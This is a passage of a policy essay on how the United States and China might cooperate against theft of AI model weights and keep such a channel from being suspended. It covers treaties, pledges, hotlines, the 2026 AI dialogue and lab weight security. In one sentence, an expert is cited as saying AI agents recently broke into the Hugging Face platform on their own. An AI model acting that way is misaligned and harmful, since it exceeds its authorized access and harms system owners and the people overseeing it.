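Based on the 2023 precedent, Beijing might seek concessions on the Entity List. It might ask Washington to remove Zhipu, which the Commerce Department listed in January 2025, or to promise not to add DeepSeek or Moonshot. The promise would be easier to give, because the committee that runs the list must agree unanimously to remove a name but can avoid adding one by doing nothing.

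Some Americans want to create this kind of leverage on purpose. In April 2026 a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require the government to identify companies that extract American models and would let the president freeze their property. Just Security argues that the president's freedom not to freeze property is useful because he could spare companies that stopped and gave commitments Washington could verify. The fentanyl tariff gave Washington similar leverage, but it also gave China a reason to save its concessions for a deal.

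Beijing might want computing power more than either. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule restricts sales of AI chips to some data centers abroad and adds license requirements for five more countries (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It also covers certain foreign data centers that rent advanced computing power to Chinese companies over the internet. Some operators need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and the department will decide case by case, VOA reports. Such permissions are easy to bargain with because officials can grant a few without changing the rule.

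They would be valuable to China. VOA cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power.

Washington would probably refuse to loosen its chip controls in exchange for Chinese help against model theft. Cyprus Mail reported that the United States would not negotiate the controls at the September summit. The 2023 delisting did little to weaken its position in the competition with China, but loosening chip controls would help Chinese laboratories catch up, in return for protection against thefts that might do the same.

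Beijing could also ask for access to American models. In its September statement, the Commerce Ministry complained about "broad geographical restrictions" in American companies' user agreements. But the companies write those agreements, so Washington could not simply trade the restrictions away.

The most likely bargain is more modest. The MPS wants fugitives back, and the two countries already returned some to each other in 2026. If the FBI asked for a gang's server and the MPS asked for a murder suspect in return, both requests would be ordinary police work, and neither government would have to change its chip controls or tariffs.

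## How a channel could be made harder to suspend

A safeguard can make suspension harm the government that announces it, or let some of the work continue afterward. The United States and China have tried several arrangements that might have done one or the other, but none has yet kept police cooperation going through a serious dispute.

### A binding agreement

The 2000 legal assistance agreement requires the two countries to answer each other's requests, but China halted legal assistance in August 2022 anyway. It faced few consequences, because the United States had no court to complain to and China lost only whatever American help its prosecutors had been getting.

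An outright ban on suspension in a new agreement would probably add little. The 2000 agreement gives neither side a right to suspend it as a whole, but China suspended cooperation anyway.

A notice period might protect the channel better. The two governments could agree that any suspension would take effect only after 60 days, and that urgent requests sent before then would still have to be answered. Suppose China announced a suspension over another visit like Pelosi's, and a week after the visit the FBI traced stolen weights to a rented server in Hangzhou. A Chinese police officer could preserve the server's logs without defying the announcement. Beijing could still order the officer to wait, but doing so would break a specific promise.

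### A pledge between presidents

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. They also promised to cooperate with requests to investigate cybercrime, collect electronic evidence and stop malicious activity from their territory. Those three kinds of help cover nearly everything the FBI would want done about the Hangzhou server.

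The presidents set up a ministerial dialogue to review how well each side answered the other's requests, with a hotline for stalled ones. The US attorney general and the secretary of homeland security led the American side. The Chinese side included the MPS, the justice ministry and the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency.

Xi made the pledge under pressure. In 2014, American prosecutors had indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking, and in the weeks before his visit the press reported that Washington was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from stolen secrets. Shortly before Xi arrived, Chinese police reportedly arrested several hackers whom American officials had identified.

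FireEye, an American security company, studied 262 intrusions by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China. It reported in June 2016 that the number of intrusions had dropped steeply, but that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The indictments may have contributed, and so may Xi's reorganization of the army, whose units had done much of the more easily detected hacking. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so some of the decline may reflect hackers who had learned to hide.

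Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government tried to break into American technology and drug companies within three weeks of the agreement. The pledge didn't end the practice, though it may have reduced it for two or three years. By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The next month, American prosecutors charged two men with hacking dozens of companies in association with the Ministry of State Security, which was represented in the dialogue.

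The dialogue met three times, in December 2015, June 2016 and December 2016. The Trump administration replaced it with the law enforcement and cybersecurity dialogue of October 2017, which seems to have met only once. The two governments stopped setting dates as their dispute over tariffs and technology grew, but neither announced a suspension.

The pledge worked for a time, probably more because of the threat of sanctions than because of the dialogue. After Washington imposed tariffs on China in 2018, partly because of technology theft, Beijing had less to lose by breaking the pledge. A pledge about stolen AI models would have the same weakness if China made it mainly to avoid a penalty.

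### An emergency line

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon off the coast of South Carolina. The Pentagon promptly asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and China declined. Its defense ministry said several days later that Washington had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation. Austin didn't hold substantive talks with a Chinese defense minister again until April 2024.

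It is unclear whether China had formally cut off any military hotline by then. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Beijing suspended the hotline in August 2022 and agreed in November 2023 to reopen it, after which the two sides rarely used it. But suspending a hotline was not among China's eight countermeasures of August 2022, and the White House said at the time that some military lines remained open. In either case, the obstacle was China's decision not to talk, not the equipment.

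Declining a call is even easier than suspending a channel, because a government doesn't have to announce it or give a reason. A call between defense ministers is also a political event, and if Wei had accepted, Beijing might have seemed to be letting the incident pass.

A channel against model theft would be harder to suspend if technicians ran it at each end. An engineer in Beijing can confirm that a server's logs are safe without conceding anything about Taiwan or balloons. His superiors could still tell him not to answer, but they would have to think of giving that order.

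The two militaries are trying to improve their own arrangements. Their Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. UA.News calls this the group's first meeting, but Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) calls it the fourth. UA.News also says it was the first since late September, when China announced faster work on a memorandum about crisis communication. Later in November, the two sides held their annual maritime safety meeting, one of the contacts China canceled in 2022. The meetings show that military contacts have recovered, but neither government has had to rely on them in a crisis like the balloon incident.

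### A treaty with many members

Breaking a bilateral agreement disappoints only Washington, but if China suspended cooperation under a treaty with dozens of members, it could annoy many more governments, including some whose help it wants.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime is the obvious candidate. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It gained 72 signatories there, including China, Russia, Britain and the European Union, but the United States did not sign. The convention binds only those that ratify it, so signing alone doesn't oblige a government to answer requests. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

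The convention would suit the Hangzhou case quite well. Each member must make breaking into computer systems a crime and name a contact point that is available 24 hours a day. A member can ask another to preserve stored data quickly, for at least 60 days, before it sends the full request for evidence. If both countries had ratified the convention, the FBI could ask for the logs in the first hours, when Chinese help would be most useful.

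Like any member, China could still refuse a request for legal assistance to protect its sovereignty or other essential interests, much as under the 2000 agreement. It could also refuse if it had substantial grounds to believe the other state wanted to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnicity. Members can take disputes to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of that when it joins.

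Human rights groups, including Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, oppose the convention because it covers much more than hacking. Members must help each other collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning an offense with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Some governments impose such sentences for criticizing officials or for same-sex relationships. The groups also object that the convention leaves limits on surveillance largely to each country's own law, and that prosecutors could charge security researchers who probe systems for flaws.

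Supporters point to the grounds for refusal and to an article ruling out any reading that permits the suppression of human rights. The grounds for refusal would let a country such as Germany decline to help another government find a dissident, but they protect the dissident much less if the government receiving the request also wants to silence him.

Even in a channel that China couldn't suspend, Washington would need broad grounds for refusing requests, so that it didn't help Beijing pursue its critics. Beijing could use the same grounds to refuse help with a stolen model. A treaty limited to a few crimes, such as breaking into a computer to copy a model, would need fewer exceptions.

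The drug record is also a test of whether a channel with many members is less likely to be suspended. Both countries belong to the 1988 UN convention against drug trafficking, which requires members to give each other "the widest measure" of legal assistance. China still suspended counternarcotics cooperation with the United States in August 2022. During the suspension, China stayed active in the UN's drug commission, but joint casework nearly stopped. The treaty seems to have preserved China's participation in meetings much better than its help with investigations.

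Other members could still act as intermediaries. If Chinese police were refusing American requests, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates could make its own request about the Hangzhou server, provided the thieves had also broken its laws. That would take longer, and the thieves need only hours to copy the weights.

### The AI talks since 2024

The two governments also opened a channel for AI itself. Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in 2023 to hold talks, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House and the State Department led the American delegation, and the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese one. The Americans raised misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The governments held no second round before Biden left office, so the talks lapsed much as the cyber dialogue had.

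Trump and Xi revived the idea of AI talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports that former officials thought such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. If they are right, Washington would lose that insight by suspending the talks, even if the talks produced no agreement.

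The first session took place in New York on 20 September 2026, during trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer represented the United States, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry said the session was held under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

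Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the dialogue in November. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's Foreign Ministry calls it the China-US AI Dialogue.

Public reports do not confirm that the November session took place. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two sides had set it for 27 November and were preparing it within the trade mechanism, but no other report gives that date. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote in a Caixin column on 24 November that the session was still due that month.

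The presidents themselves discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against safety risks and said AI must always stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterward that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The 2015 pledge at least had a published text that American officials could later accuse China of violating.

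### Whether the channel covers theft

Neither government has named model theft as a subject for the dialogue. The nearest thing in the public accounts is a broader remark by Xi, who told Trump in September that the two countries could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to China's account of the talks (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). That phrase could cover anything from deepfakes to terrorists with a stolen model.

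Bessent has been more specific about what he wants, but none of the measures he listed concerns model theft. He said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and he described a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

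Much depends on what counts as an incident. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in comments to AFP whether the text defines the word, giving a stolen model as his first example. He also asked who would be at each end of the line.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* were mostly thinking of dangers other than model theft. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into websites or other systems in either country on its own, as OpenAI's agents had recently done to the AI platform Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested accidents that cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson also included deliberate attacks using AI, so her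 version would cover a gang that used a stolen model, though perhaps only after the gang had attacked someone.

Triolo said that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. This would be awkward for theft, because an American laboratory whose weights had just been stolen might not want Beijing to know. Chinese intelligence would learn from the alert that copies were in circulation and might be for sale. Triolo also thought the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information, and a theft alert would be about as sensitive as anything sent through it.

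The officials involved are also the wrong ones for police work. The public accounts of the September session name nobody from the MPS, the FBI or either country's justice ministry. He Lifeng's team could pass a message about the Hangzhou server to the police, but in the 2015 dialogue police officials took part directly.

### An AI channel inside the trade talks

The two governments have tied AI to the disputes that divide them most often by putting it into the trade consultations. Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China, and his department also helped write the November restrictions on AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent would be asking He Lifeng for help with a stolen model while limiting China's supply of the chips that run such models.

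Placing AI talks inside the trade mechanism could still protect the channel in some crises. In August 2022 Beijing suspended police and climate work over Taiwan but spared the economic and trade talks, where it hoped for tariff relief. If it did so again, the AI talks might continue through a Taiwan crisis that stopped the drug channel.

A trade crisis would be different, and one may be coming. On 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20% on China, over excess manufacturing capacity, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*. China's Commerce Ministry asked Washington to return to dialogue and reserved the right to respond. Officials were due to discuss AI two days after the tariff announcement, if United Daily News had the date right.

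Beijing has put conditions on police cooperation more directly than on the AI dialogue. In Shenzhen, Xi said that work on counternarcotics, repatriation and online fraud could deepen if it was based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson had applied the same three words to the whole relationship in September. He said China was willing to keep talking about AI and called the dialogue integral to that relationship, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He attached no condition to the talks themselves, though Beijing could still halt them if it decided that the relationship had gone wrong.

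### What suspension would cost

The safeguards differ in what a government gives up by suspending and in what it leaves running.

| Safeguard | Cost to the side that suspends | What still works during a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral legal agreement | Little beyond the other side's help with evidence | The agreement itself, so work can restart without a new negotiation |
| Presidents' pledge with a dialogue | A leader's credibility, and any sanctions the other side was holding back | Almost nothing once ministers stop meeting |
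| Emergency line | Very little, since nobody has to announce an unanswered call | The line, if someone chooses to pick up |
| Multilateral treaty | Complaints from other members, and perhaps some of their help | Cooperation with other members, who may pass on requests |
| AI dialogue inside trade talks | Possible setbacks on tariffs and chips | Separate police contacts, unless the same side halts those too |

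No design on this list is enough by itself to make suspension a serious loss for the country that suspends. What that country loses is mostly the benefit it was getting from the channel. In 2022 China was getting little from drug cooperation, so it had little to lose by stopping.

Washington could make the channel harder to suspend by making it more useful to the MPS. It could accept Chinese requests about models stolen from ByteDance or Alibaba, and answer them quickly. It could also handle model theft in the same channel as online fraud and fugitives, where China already wants American help. If the FBI were handling 20 Chinese requests when a new Taiwan crisis began, the MPS would have a reason to argue against suspension. But a larger channel would also give Beijing more cooperation to threaten to suspend, and Washington would sometimes have to turn down requests about dissidents that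 were presented as fraud cases.

The record of drug cooperation suggests that domestic rules survive a suspension better than channels do. China's 2019 ban on fentanyl-related substances stayed in force throughout the suspension. A Chinese rule on computing could work the same way. For example, Beijing could require companies that rent out large numbers of AI chips to check who their customers are, keep detailed logs and cut off anyone running a model reported as stolen. The hosting company in Hangzhou would then have its own duty to act, whether or not the two governments were cooperating.

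Beijing would need its own reasons to adopt such a rule. It resisted making chemical companies check their customers because of the cost. Beijing may be easier to persuade on AI computing, because there are far fewer sellers and the customer records would help Chinese police trace fraud gangs.

### Keeping models away from thieves

American laboratories can also make theft harder without Chinese help, through defenses that China can't suspend. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND, listed 38 ways an attacker could steal a model's weights and described five levels of protection. A laboratory at the third level should be able to withstand criminal syndicates and hostile insiders. The fifth is for the best-resourced state hackers, whom no laboratory could yet stop without help from its government, according to the report.

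Several of their recommendations are simple in principle. Laboratories should keep fewer copies of the weights, in fewer places, and give fewer employees access to them. They should also harden the software employees use to access a model, so that someone who can query the model can't copy its weights.

Security at the third level would guard against most of the thefts on which Chinese and American police might cooperate. The harder attacks would come from states, and a police channel wouldn't help much with those. Money spent on protecting the weights therefore probably achieves more than the same amount spent on diplomacy, though police would still need to find the thieves when protection failed.

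Other researchers want the two governments to work on the problem together. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, compares it to nuclear nonproliferation, in which rival powers shared an interest in keeping weapons from terrorists. The paper proposes tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights and building safeguards into models. The analogy is reasonable when it comes to motive. But uranium is bulky and hard to enrich, whereas a stolen model fits on a few hard drives, so preventing the first copy matters even more.

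The current dialogue could take up some of this without waiting for a police channel. Abiri argues that it should next address what developers must do before they release a system. The two governments could add a minimum standard for protecting model weights that each could enforce at home. Chinese and American experts would have to compare defenses only in general terms, because a detailed account of how a laboratory guards its weights would also help a spy steal them.

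### The case for keeping the leverage

All of this assumes that both governments want a channel that is hard to suspend, and they may not. China got the Institute of Forensic Science off the Entity List in 2023 because it could withhold cooperation, and Washington got new export controls from China in 2025 partly because it could withhold tariff relief. If either had promised to keep police cooperation separate from other issues, it would have given up a useful bargaining tool.

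The United States also values its freedom to suspend cooperation. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing in February 2023 over the Chinese balloon. Members of Congress who accuse China of copying American models on an industrial scale would be unlikely to welcome a promise to keep cooperating with the MPS regardless of what Chinese companies did.

Being able to suspend police cooperation may also keep Beijing from choosing a more dangerous response. A government angry about Taiwan will want to do something visible, and halting a few working groups does less immediate damage than cutting off rare earths or sending more ships into the strait.

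These are good arguments against protecting the whole relationship between the two police forces from suspension, but they are weaker for the first day or two after a criminal gang steals a powerful model. Suspending cooperation gives a government leverage when delay hurts the other side more, but a gang with a copy of the weights would threaten both countries. Both governments could exempt a very short list of actions from any future suspension, such as taking a server offline, preserving its logs and confirming that they had done so. Arrests, evidence for trial and the return of fugitives could remain open to bargaining.

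China might not honor the exemption even if both countries faced the same danger. It canceled the maritime safety talks in 2022, although a collision at sea would have threatened its own sailors. But those talks were scheduled meetings that China could skip without immediate harm, whereas refusing to disconnect a server that criminals were using to attack Chinese banks would hurt it right away.

Even this small exemption may be more than the two governments can agree on now. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could accommodate, VOA reports. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for a habit of talking first. Officials could begin with a drill in which the FBI reports a fictional stolen model on a server in Hangzhou, the MPS reports one in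 Virginia, and each side times how long the other takes to find someone with the authority to shut the server down.
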